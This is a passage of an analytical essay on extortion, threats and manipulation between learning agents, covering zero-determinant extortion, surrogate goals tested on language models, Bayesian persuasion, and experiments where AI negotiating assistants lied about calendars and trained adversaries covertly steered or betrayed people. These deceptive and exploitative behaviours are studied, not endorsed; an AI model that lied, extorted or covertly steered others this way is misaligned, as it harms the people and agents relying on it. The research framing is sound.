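The right default for the extortioner depends on the history of the game. The natural default is (1, 1) if the extortioner replaces one of two naive learners, but (3, 3) if a pair has cooperated for a hundred rounds and one of them then switches to χ = 3. People often disagree about what the default is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans considered it normal for Cuba to have no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans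 had done in Turkey. Each side could therefore accuse the other of departing from the default.

The punishing move also undermines the modest standard from the discussion of Pareto improvements, that every player is entitled to what it can guarantee itself. The learner's guarantee falls from 1 a round to −2, because the shaper could punish it every time. A learner that gets 0 then counts as receiving more than it is entitled to, only because the shaper has gained a way to hurt it. A bargaining solution that uses guaranteed payoffs as its disagreement point has the same problem. One can calculate the guarantee without the punishing move, but that requires first judging which moves are legitimate.

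### What if the shaper knows that the learner will refuse?

Another test, which doesn't need a default, is whether the target would do better if the other party knew in advance that the target wouldn't respond. A target of extortion would do better, but a trading partner would do worse, just as a shopper known never to buy bread gets no bread.

The punisher is an extorter by this test. It gets 1 less per round from punishing than from mutual defection, so it has no reason to punish a learner that it knows will never comply. That learner gets 1 per round, while a compliant one gets 0.

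Whether a ZD strategy with χ = 3 counts as extortion or a trade depends on whether the extortioner adapts to the learner. Suppose the extortioner can choose χ and knows that the learner cooperates with tit-for-tat (χ = 1) but defects against any higher χ. Its best choice is then χ = 1, which earns it 3 instead of 1. The learner also gets 3, but would get only 1.91 by complying with χ = 3, so χ = 3 is extortion. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed at χ = 3, refusing leaves the learner with 1 instead of 1.91, so χ = 3 is a trade. The moves can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the extortioner would have done with a less compliant learner.

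When the agents are programs, researchers can test this by changing the learner and rerunning the training. The M-FOS experiments come close to such a test. M-FOS left a naive learner with 1.08 a round, but a second M-FOS agent got 2.99. This suggests that M-FOS extorts the naive learner in the sense used here, since it settles for less when its partner is harder to exploit. The comparison is imperfect because the second agent also shapes the first in ways other than refusing.

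One problem with this test is that a learner can also refuse fair terms. Suppose an adaptable partner knows that the learner will cooperate only if the learner gets 3.73 and the partner gets 1.91. The partner's best response is to agree, because it would otherwise get 1. The learner would thus do better by refusing (3, 3) than by accepting it, so even an equal split would count as extortion. One solution is to consider only a learner that always defects. This learner gets 1 instead of a compliant learner's 0 against the punisher, but 1 instead of 1.91 against the ZD extortioner, so only the punisher counts as an extorter. Another solution is to count only refusals of unfair terms, but that requires one of the benchmarks for fair division.

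A reputation for refusing can prevent threats from being made. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a legal example. If courts strictly hold people responsible for what they do under threat, people have more reason to resist, and threatening them becomes less useful. But the reputation has to exist before the threatener commits to the threat. An objection in the online discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group) is that the threatener may have committed while it still expected the target to give in. A naive learner can't have such a reputation because it adjusts to whatever increases its reward, so a shaper that has observed it will expect it to yield.

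### Would the learner regret the meeting?

A simpler test is whether the target would wish it had never met the other party. People regret meeting an extortionist who creates a problem and then charges to remove it, but not a trader who sells them something they need. For example, an insurer profits from the fear of fires it doesn't start, whereas a protection racket depends on starting fires or being able to.

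Whether a learner has reason to regret meeting the χ = 3 extortioner depends on the baseline, as in the Pareto test. The learner has reason to regret it if it would otherwise have met a tit-for-tat player, but not if it would have met another naive learner. Under either baseline, it has reason to regret meeting the punisher.

The test also covers far more than threats. A naive learner does slightly worse with DUOS than with another naive learner, although DUOS achieves its preferred outcome mainly by changing its policy over time. A job applicant may regret that a stronger candidate applied, even though nobody made a threat. Regret is at most a sign that something went wrong, so we still have to find out what the other party did.

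### Is tit-for-tat's punishment a threat?

If answering each defection with a defection counts as a coercive threat, then tit-for-tat, the most admired strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, works by coercion.

Nozick describes someone who tells a talkative companion, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." This may well silence the companion, but Nozick did not consider it coercion. Talking to someone whose hearing aid is off is pointless, but it leaves the talker no worse off than keeping quiet.

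A learner that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gets 5 and then 0, a total of 5 over two rounds. Steady cooperation would have given it 6, so tit-for-tat takes away the profit from defecting plus one more point. A milder player that retaliates only two times in three takes away exactly the profit, because the learner then expects 5 and then 1, the same total as from steady cooperation.

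In the game tree, tit-for-tat isn't extortion under either default. If the default is mutual defection, surrender raises the learner's payoff from 1 to 3. If the default is mutual cooperation, surrender preserves it, so neither side gains or loses. The verdict on the χ = 3 extortioner, by contrast, depends on which default is used.

Tit-for-tat also loses nothing by retaliating when the other player keeps defecting, since it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. This makes its retaliation closer to a warning. The handout on Nozick describes an employer who announces that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would prefer to stay open and adopts the plan to sway the vote, but a warning if the employer would close anyway and only wants to inform the workers. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but makes the announcement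 to sway the vote. A tit-for-tat player that defects both to protect itself and to influence the learner is in much the same position.

A harder case is a shaper that uses the punishing move to enforce cooperation. It cooperates as long as the learner does, and punishes after each defection. A learner that complies gets 3, and one that defies it gets −2. Since −2 is below every baseline considered so far, this is clearly a threat. It isn't extortion in the game tree, because giving in doesn't leave the learner worse off than the default. The learner gets 3 by giving in, and would get only 1 if the shaper knew it would always defect. The shaper uses the threat to bring about a fair outcome that is better for both than mutual defection.

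Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a threat coercive. On what Kiener calls *moralised* views, only illegitimate proposals coerce, so "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive but "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not. On *non-moralised* views, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman just as a robber coerces a victim, and whether the officer is justified is a separate question. The non-moralised view seems more useful for judging shapers, because one can then establish that a shaper uses threats before deciding whether those threats are justified. Some may well be. Hobbes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, thought that without a power able to punish, it would be irrational to be the first to keep one's side of a bargain, which is much the same problem as in the prisoner's dilemma.

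### Threats between AI systems

A threat works only if the target believes it, and the punisher's threat is hard to believe because carrying it out lowers the punisher's own payoff by 1 each round. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what could go wrong when AI systems interact, discusses credible commitments, which help agents trust each other but also make threats more effective. Even credible promises can help an extorter. For example, ransomware victims are more likely to pay if they believe the hacker will restore their data.

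The survey distinguishes threats against people from threats against the AI systems that act for them. For example, someone might threaten to reveal private information that a surveillance tool has extracted, or hack an AI system to limit its resources. If the ability to attack other systems grows faster than the ability to defend them, this kind of conflict could require fewer resources, become more widespread and be harder to detect.

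One remedy is to restrict which commitments AI agents may make and to keep humans able to intervene. But a threat may be credible only because no human can call it off, which gives the threatener a reason to hand the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. A ban on all commitments would also prevent agents from defending themselves by committing to refuse threats. Reputation may be a better remedy, because an agent could acquire a reputation for carrying out threats only by accepting the losses from doing so and escaping punishment afterwards.

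### Surrogate goals

Refusing a threat is risky because the other side may carry it out, and a *surrogate goal* is meant to reduce the damage if they do. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with an example. Bob's AI agent makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care about Alice burning $100 exactly as much as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get her way. Carrying out this threat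 would cost her the same amount but would not hurt Bob.

Suppose the shaper in the punisher's game can also burn its own payoff, which gives the shaper 0 and the learner's owner 1. The owner has the learner treat burning as if it gave the owner −2, and the learner gives in to 70 per cent of threats. Under the original threat, the owner averages 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. Under the surrogate threat, the owner averages 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The shaper averages 3.5 in both cases. This is a safe Pareto improvement, but the demand is as coercive as before, and a learner that gives in still gets 0.

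The scheme works only if the agent reacts to both threats the same way. If it gives in less often to the surrogate threat, Alice has a reason to go back to the ordinary one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the money it would cost to spread them. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

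For each scenario, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses and compared how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat with how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate one. They tried four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones. This used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
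- A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate context, so the model that made the decision never saw any mention of surrogate goals.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 are less reliable because the model often refused to translate, leaving answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

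A surrogate goal could also have side effects. For instance, an agent might waste resources on preventing people from burning money when nobody was making a threat. To check, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody used this as a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 per cent when the models reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 per cent when they did not. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent. The three-step procedure therefore seems the best choice overall.

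The experiments leave out much of what makes threats difficult. The models could only give in or refuse, and no adaptive opponent chose which threat to make. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the instructions for the default behaviour had to steer them towards more varied and sensible responses. Surrogate goals can't solve the more basic problem of a model giving in to pointless threats, such as one about pineapple pizza.

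Even a perfectly implemented surrogate goal may fail if the other side has reason to reject it. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that surrogate goals have the advantage of preserving each side's bargaining power, so nobody has to agree on what is fair. But an agent that expects failed negotiations to do less damage may demand more, so the other party will want assurance that accepting the arrangement won't raise the demands it faces. One possible condition is that each agent demands what it would have demanded if the other had declined to take part. DiGiovanni leaves open whether this is enough, or whether the demands must also match what the agent would have asked for had it known beforehand that the other would decline.

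## Persuasion, deception and manipulation

A shaper can mislead a learner without threatening anyone or lying, as the friend who always chose Stravinsky did. Judging such cases requires a criterion based on how the influence works. Plausibly, influence is legitimate if it gives the learner accurate evidence or real incentives and the learner responds to them by its own standards.

A sound argument and an honest job offer both meet this criterion. A lie fails because the evidence is false, and hypnosis fails because the person doesn't respond by their own standards. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, make similar distinctions for AI agents that influence each other. In persuasion, the target takes in information, arguments or framings and comes to prefer the requested action. In deception, the influencer gives the target false premises. In coercion, the influencer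 makes threats and imposes penalties.

These definitions leave some cases unclear. An accurate framing can still influence a listener through a quirk in how they think. Many people would call that *manipulation*, meaning influence that is neither open rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers disagree about what all cases of manipulation have in common.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. According to the first, manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as well as people imagine. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's popular version defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

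Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against the first account with a case he calls Trust Me. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, they spend those two months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. You had good reasons for everything you came to believe, including that this person was reliable. Yet if you later found their diary, you could reasonably conclude that they had been manipulating you all along.

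In another of Gorin's cases, a candidate cares only about global warming but campaigns on whatever policies poll well. Even if those policies are right and her arguments for them are good, she picked them only because they would get her elected. Gorin explains that manipulators care whether a reason works, and a good reason often works better than a bad one.

The second account treats manipulation as trickery. Iago tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, and a guilt trip tricks someone into more guilt than the situation deserves. Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone until the parent gives in is a counterexample, because the parent knows what the teenager wants and why, and believes nothing false.

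The third account is that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Nagging fits this account, but Iago manipulates Othello with hardly any pressure, so not all manipulation can consist of pressure. Most defenders of the account claim only that some of it does.

One could join the last two accounts with an "or", but that wouldn't explain why we use one word for both. Robert Noggle has more recently proposed that trickery and pressure both induce a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work and thinks we see an influence as manipulation when it looks like operating a person as one would operate a mechanism. This almost literally describes LOLA, which differentiates through the other learner's update rule. But two LOLA agents that teach each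 other tit-for-tat also operate each other in this way, and it's hard to see how this wrongs either of them.

Gorin's Trust Me case is also a problem for the criterion. Everything the target received was accurate, and the target responded by their own standards, so the influence passes. We could accept this and locate the fault in the influencer's plan, or we could add a condition about the influencer's aims. The first response seems right for a finished interaction, since the target got two months of good advice and no lie. But aims matter a great deal during an ongoing interaction, because a shaper that cooperates only to prepare for later exploitation has the same early record as one that will cooperate throughout.

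### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) leave the definition of manipulation open. They describe four dimensions along which definitions differ and ask how one might measure each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence another party if doing so raises the system's reward in training. In a causal diagram of the training setup, the incentive appears as a path from the system's actions to its reward through the other party's behaviour or beliefs. For LOLA, the path runs through the other learner's next step, $\Delta\theta^2$. Designers can hide this incentive from the system by having it optimise as though its outputs had no effect on the other party, as a naive learner does with its partner.

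*Intent* requires more than an incentive, because a system may never act on one. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. A possible test is to change how the other party responds and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. M-FOS would probably adapt if it were retrained against a different learner. A ZD extortioner keeps the same four probabilities whatever happens, so any intent belongs to whoever chose them.

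*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking people, because they may misunderstand how the system works and the question itself can prompt them to answer yes.

*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. The person's initial state is a poor baseline because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. Carroll and colleagues therefore discuss attempts to estimate how a person would have changed without the system.

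Ward, in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, builds a definition from influence and harm alone. At an equilibrium, an agent has an *influence incentive* over another's action if that action would have been different had the agent not played optimally. This is a *manipulation incentive* if the influence lowers the target's payoff and a *cooperation incentive* if it raises it:

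$$\text{manipulation: } V^2_{\text{influenced}} < V^2_{\text{otherwise}},\qquad \text{cooperation: } V^2_{\text{influenced}} > V^2_{\text{otherwise}}.$$

The definition is easy to apply to shapers. Compared with the naive outcome, DUOS leaves its learner worse off, and the shaper in the stag hunt leaves its learner better off. But for a single learner, this is close to the Pareto test. Lying to a learner for its own good would count as cooperation. In Ward's example, an AI agent poisons a person to stop them from giving feedback to a rival assistant. Most people would call this assault, but the definition counts it as manipulation.

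A commenter objected that almost any message to a group makes somebody worse off, so the definition would classify nearly all public communication as manipulation. The commenter conceded that this doesn't follow when only one target's payoff matters, as in most shaping experiments.

Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make the target behave in any way at all, and doesn't care which behaviour goes with which preferences, an observer learns nothing about the target's preferences by watching it. If a learner is that easy to influence, its steady cooperation hardly shows that it likes the terms.

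### A learner without beliefs

A naive learner doesn't deliberate and has no beliefs that could be false. Asking whether influence bypasses reason therefore doesn't help distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence, since either all influence on such a learner bypasses reason or none does. Covertness doesn't distinguish them either, because the learner is as unaware of tit-for-tat as it is of DUOS.

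Incentive and intent concern the shaper, so they carry over unchanged. Harm and pressure carry over too, since both need only payoffs. Trickery has a fairly close counterpart in a learner that keeps running estimates of what its actions are worth, such as a Q-learner. Let $\hat q(a)$ be its estimate for action $a$, and $q(a)$ what the action will actually earn against this shaper from now on. The error is

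$$e(a) = \hat q(a) - q(a).$$

A shaper gives such a learner accurate evidence if its moves bring the error towards zero. It gives a real incentive if it changes $q(a)$ itself and the change lasts long enough for the learner to benefit from it. It misleads the learner if it profits from an error that it creates or maintains. (The next section covers how a shaper can profit from a learner that adapts slowly.) On this reading, a program can be misled without believing anything, though whether this wrongs the program is a separate question.

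### The prosecutor and the judge

The criterion asks for accurate evidence, but accurate evidence can serve the person who supplies it far better than the person who receives it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. (Strictly, she is indifferent at exactly one half, and the model lets her convict.)

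The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone.

Suppose the investigation always produces a damaging report on the guilty, and does so on the innocent with probability $x$. When the judge sees a damaging report, she convicts as long as

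$$0.3 \ge 0.7x, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x \le 3/7.$$

The share of defendants convicted is $0.3 + 0.7x$, which rises with $x$, so the prosecutor picks $x = 3/7$. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty. She makes no mistake in her reasoning, because half of the defendants with damaging reports are guilty.

| Investigation | Convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Innocent but convicted | Judge is right |
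|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Fully informative | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The only general limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's final beliefs must average to her initial belief. Here, she puts the probability of guilt at one half in 60 per cent of cases and at zero in the other 40 per cent, which averages to 0.3.

The prosecutor succeeds only if he is bound to report honestly. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) compares this case with cheap talk, where the prosecutor can say whatever he likes. He would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would have no reason to listen.

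This influence easily meets the criterion. The evidence is accurate, the judge responds by her own standards, and she knows that the prosecutor chose the investigation to maximise convictions. Yet she is right no more often than she would be without any evidence. A fully informative investigation would have made her right every time, so the prosecutor's choice deprives her of all the value that evidence could have had for her. The investigation also replaces wrongful acquittals with wrongful convictions. Without it, 30 per cent of all defendants are guilty people who go free, and with it, 30 per cent are innocent people whom she convicts. Defendants would not consider these errors equally bad, although the judge's payoffs treat them that way.

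A rational judge never does worse on average by looking at the evidence, but a learner that takes evidence at face value can. In the prompts used by *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a language model plays the judge, and the prosecutor may withhold some of the evidence, but everything he reveals is true.

Suppose the prosecutor runs two independent tests, each of which incriminates 80 per cent of the guilty and 30 per cent of the innocent, and shows the judge only the incriminating results. A judge who takes a single incriminating result at face value puts the probability of guilt at 53 per cent and convicts. She is right in only 63 per cent of cases, fewer than if she had acquitted everyone. A judge who knows that there were two tests, and assumes that any result she isn't shown favoured the defendant, convicts only when she sees two incriminating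 results. She is right in 83 per cent of cases.

Both judges saw the same true evidence, so "accurate evidence" has to cover how the shaper selects the items as well as the items themselves. Whether a selection misleads depends on how the learner interprets it. A naive learner makes the same mistake as the first judge and the friend who never heard Bach. It learns from what it experiences without asking why it had those experiences and no others.

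The prosecutor's original method can also work on a receiver that has no beliefs. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) treats Bayesian persuasion as a special case of a more general problem, in which one party steers another that learns from experience. A judge could count how often each verdict turned out to be right after each kind of report. After a clean report, acquittal is always right. After a damaging report, each verdict is right half the time if $x = 3/7$, so the prosecutor need only make $x$ slightly smaller for conviction to be right more often.

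### Extortion also passes

The χ = 3 extortioner also meets the criterion. Its strategy stays fixed, so the learner's past experience is a good guide to what will happen next, and cooperation gives the learner a higher payoff than defection. With $\hat q$ and $q$ as above, the error shrinks towards zero as the learner gains experience.

An incentive can be real even if the influencer creates it by withholding its own cooperation. An extortioner creates its incentive this way, but so does tit-for-tat, and so does an employer who pays only those who turn up for work. Ruling out every incentive that the influencer controls would leave hardly any legitimate incentives.

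The criterion isn't sufficient, because the extortioner can take three-quarters of the surplus by honest means, and the prosecutor can honestly keep the judge from gaining anything. A complaint about either has to be based on how the gains are divided or on the effect on others, such as the innocent defendants. The criterion can still be useful as one condition among several, because it identifies a fault that payoffs alone may not reveal.

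### Lying about a calendar

Smith and colleagues measured how much an AI agent can gain by being dishonest. Two assistants, each working for a different person, negotiated a time for a one-hour meeting. Each saw only its own person's calendar, which had eight slots. One slot was preferred, some were acceptable, and the rest were undesirable because they were already booked. In all 50 pairs of calendars, each person's preferred slot was already booked for the other, and exactly one slot was acceptable to both.

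The influencing assistant scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or for no meeting. The target assistant's instructions stayed the same while the influencing assistant's varied.

| Influencer's instructions | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | Costly slot or no meeting | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 0.511 |
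| Persuade, without fabricating | 36.3% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 0.506 |
| No need to keep to the truth | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 |

After allowing for differences between pairs of models, Smith and colleagues estimate that deception raised the influencer's score by 0.28 or 0.29, depending on which runs they include. Some of this could come from stubbornness, because the deceivers also had instructions to hold out for their preferred slot. But the persuaders had the same instructions and gained nothing on average, so most of the gain seems to come from the freedom to lie. (A further condition used coercion, but those runs had a lower limit on messages and didn't let the influencer concede, so the scores aren't comparable.)

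The persuaders had little truthful support for their request, because the slot they wanted suited one side and disrupted the other's day, and another slot was acceptable to both. When the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, it offered a compromise in 94 per cent of the persuasion runs and gave up its own booked hour in only 1 per cent. Against deceivers, it offered a compromise in 36 per cent of runs and gave up the hour in 53 per cent. Responding by its own standards didn't protect it, because it was applying them to false information.

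Deception also produced more meetings than persuasion. 13.4 per cent of deception runs ended without one, compared with 34.9 per cent of persuasion runs, where the influencer often never agreed to a compromise. A test that counted only successful agreements would favour the liars. But almost every meeting at the influencer's preferred slot made the other person give up an hour that was already taken, so a test of fair division would count against the liars as well.

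### Steering people with real rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, steered people without the false statements involved in deception about a calendar. They trained a neural network to predict how people choose in a given task, then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this network, since training it on people would have taken far too long. They then tested the adversary on volunteers.

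In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley or sad face showed whether they had won a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the task, so anyone who always chose the same square would have won 25 times, whichever it was. The adversary aimed to make people prefer one particular square.

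The adversary trained against a network that had learned from the choices of 484 people. In a test with 157 others, participants chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, although equal rewards might suggest 50 per cent. Simulations showed that the adversary put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. All the feedback was true, but people saw a sample that favoured one side, much as the judge did when the prosecutor left out a test. The same approach worked on simulated Q-learners, which chose the target 73.4 per cent of the time.

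Another task was a trust game played over several rounds. An investor decides how much money to give a trustee, the money grows on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues had people play the investor and trained two adversaries to play the trustee. One, trained to maximise its own earnings, learned to build up trust and then betray it. The other, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, led people towards equal outcomes.

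The profit-seeking trustee resembles a version of Gorin's Trust Me case that includes the lie. The investor has good reason to respond to the early repayments, which are real money, but they are poor evidence about later rounds. Suppose the investor starts each round with 20 units and any money sent triples, as in the usual version of the game. If the investor sends everything for ten rounds, and the trustee returns half for nine rounds and nothing in the last, the investor ends up with 270 units and the trustee with 330. The investor would have had 200 by never sending anything. The exchange can therefore pass the Pareto test even though the trustee betrayed the investor, and the fault lies in how the trustee obtained the last 20 units.

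### Is covert steering to a fair result acceptable?

The other trustee is a harder case, because it uses the same machinery for a purpose that most people would approve of. Its result may be less fair than it sounds, though. If the investor sends $s$ units in a round and the trustee returns $r$, the investor has $20 - s + r$ and the trustee has $3s - r$. These are equal when

$$r = 2s - 10.$$

If the investor sends 20 and gets back 30, both players end up with 30. They also end up equal, with 15 each, if the investor sends 5 and gets nothing back, although the investor would have had 20 by keeping the money. An adversary rewarded only for equality gets the same reward in both cases. Equal gains over the starting position would require $r = 2s$, so an investor who sends everything would end up with 40 and the trustee with 20.

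Even if the result is fair by any reasonable standard, the fact that the trustee has to return some amount, and that any amount will influence the investor, does not by itself justify steering. Defenders of *nudges*, small changes in how choices are presented that are meant to help people choose better, often argue that influence is unavoidable in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a passenger on a crowded train, who is bound to bump into people but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

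People tend to object to manipulation even when it helps, so showing that nobody is worse off may not be a full defence. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Irving may well be right overall, but it would have been better to help her another way if he could. This suggests that the manipulation counts against the act even though something more important outweighs it.

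In the trust game, a trustee can often earn the investor's trust without covert steering, by reliably returning a fair share. The investor then has accurate evidence, and the trustee has nothing to hide. Covert steering adds something only if the trustee also exploits quirks in how people respond, for instance by timing small and large repayments to keep investments at a target level. The final payoffs may be the same in both cases, but one could tell them apart by running the trustee's policy against a simulated investor without the quirks and checking whether it still reaches the fair result.

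Hidden steering also makes it hard for people to tell whether the adversary acting as trustee has the fair objective or the selfish one, and they may not notice the difference until it betrays them. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) proposes a way to audit reward schedules for covert steering, using very small neural networks whose workings people can inspect. Such an audit could detect steering, but someone would still have to judge whether its purpose was fair.

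Covertly steering people to a fair result seems acceptable only when no open method would work and the stakes are high enough to outweigh the objection to it. The case for allowing it is much stronger with a naive learner, because such a learner has no deliberation to interfere with and couldn't use an explanation. A shaper that steers it to (3, 3) in the prisoner's dilemma therefore withholds nothing it could have used.

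## Exploiting the learning rule itself

A shaper that gives a learner accurate feedback and real rewards can profit from the learner in two ways. It can create an incentive that a fully rational partner would also respond to, as a shop does by posting a price. Or it can rely on a weakness in how the learner learns from experience, as a shop does by giving a product away until customers take it out of habit, then charging more than it is worth to them. Researchers who study learning in games separate these two sources of profit by comparing what the shaper earned with what it could have earned from a partner that knew its strategy and responded optimally.

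### Regret and mean-based learning

*Regret* is how much more a learner would have earned by a specified alternative way of playing, against the same moves of the other player. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the shaper's and the learner's moves in round $t$, and $u_L$ the learner's payoff. *External regret* compares the learner with the best single action over all $T$ rounds:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_L(a_t,b)-u_L(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

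*Swap regret* compares it with the best rule $\pi$ for replacing actions, such as "play Middle wherever you played Right":

$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_L(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u_L(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

A learner has *no regret* of a given kind if its average regret of that kind per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the other player does. Having no external regret is a fairly modest requirement. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a standard method called exponential weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely the more it would have earned so far. With $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the method's average external regret is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k / T}$. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.02.

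Exponential weights is also *mean-based*, which means that it rarely plays an action whose past record is clearly worse than another's. Let $\sigma_t(b)$ be the total that action $b$ would have earned up to round $t$. A learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if

$$\sigma_t(b) < \sigma_t(b') - \gamma T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{learner plays } b) \le \gamma,$$

and mean-based if $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Such a learner gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones, so it can take a long time to notice that the shaper has changed its behaviour.

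### The Stackelberg value as a dividing line

The *Stackelberg value* is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy in advance when the other player knows it and responds optimally. If $\alpha$ is a mixture of the shaper's moves and $BR(\alpha)$ the set of the learner's best responses to it, the value is

$$V = \max_{\alpha}\;\max_{b\,\in\,BR(\alpha)} u_S(\alpha,b).$$

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under a mild condition on the learner's actions, a shaper can earn almost $V$ per round against any learner without external regret. The shaper only has to play nearly the same mixture $\alpha$ in every round and wait for the learner to find its best response. It needs to know the payoffs but not the learning rule.

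This makes $V$ a natural threshold. A shaper that averages $V$ or less could have earned as much from a fully rational partner. If it averages more, the excess must come from how the learner learns.

### Up, then Down

Deng and colleagues use a small game to show that the excess can be large. The shaper's payoff is listed first, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
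|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Down prefers Middle. Suppose the shaper commits to playing Up with probability $p$. If $p$ is below $1/2$, the learner's best response is Middle, and the shaper gets −2. If $p$ is between $1/2$ and $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, the best response is Right, and the shaper gets $2-4p$, which is at most 0. For higher $p$, the learner plays Left and the shaper gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

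Against a mean-based learner, the shaper can play Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and, for simplicity, that the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, switching away from Left as soon as another action ties with it.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | Learner's next move |
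|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

The shaper earns nothing for 550 rounds and then 2 per round for the remaining 450, an average of 0.9 per round. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the average approaches 1. Real mean-based learners change actions more gradually, but this reduces the shaper's average payoff by only a vanishing amount if $\varepsilon$ is large enough compared with $\gamma$.

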